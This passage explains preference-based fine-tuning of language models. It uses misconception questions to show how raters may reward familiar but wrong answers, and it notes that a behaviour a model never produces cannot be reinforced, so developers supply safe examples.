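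The finished model correctly answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks, rejecting the common saying. But it still chose Presley instead of Perkins when asked for the surname of a singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. Most raters could reject the saying from general knowledge, though many would probably accept Presley because the familiar name looks right to them.

A practice also has to appear in a model's answers before anyone can reward it. The formula multiplies the starting probability, so a practice that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward. If a model writes the safe version once in a million attempts, raters who compare only the model's own answers will almost never see it. Developers then have to supply the safe version, either as examples for instruction tuning or as one of the answers in each pair.
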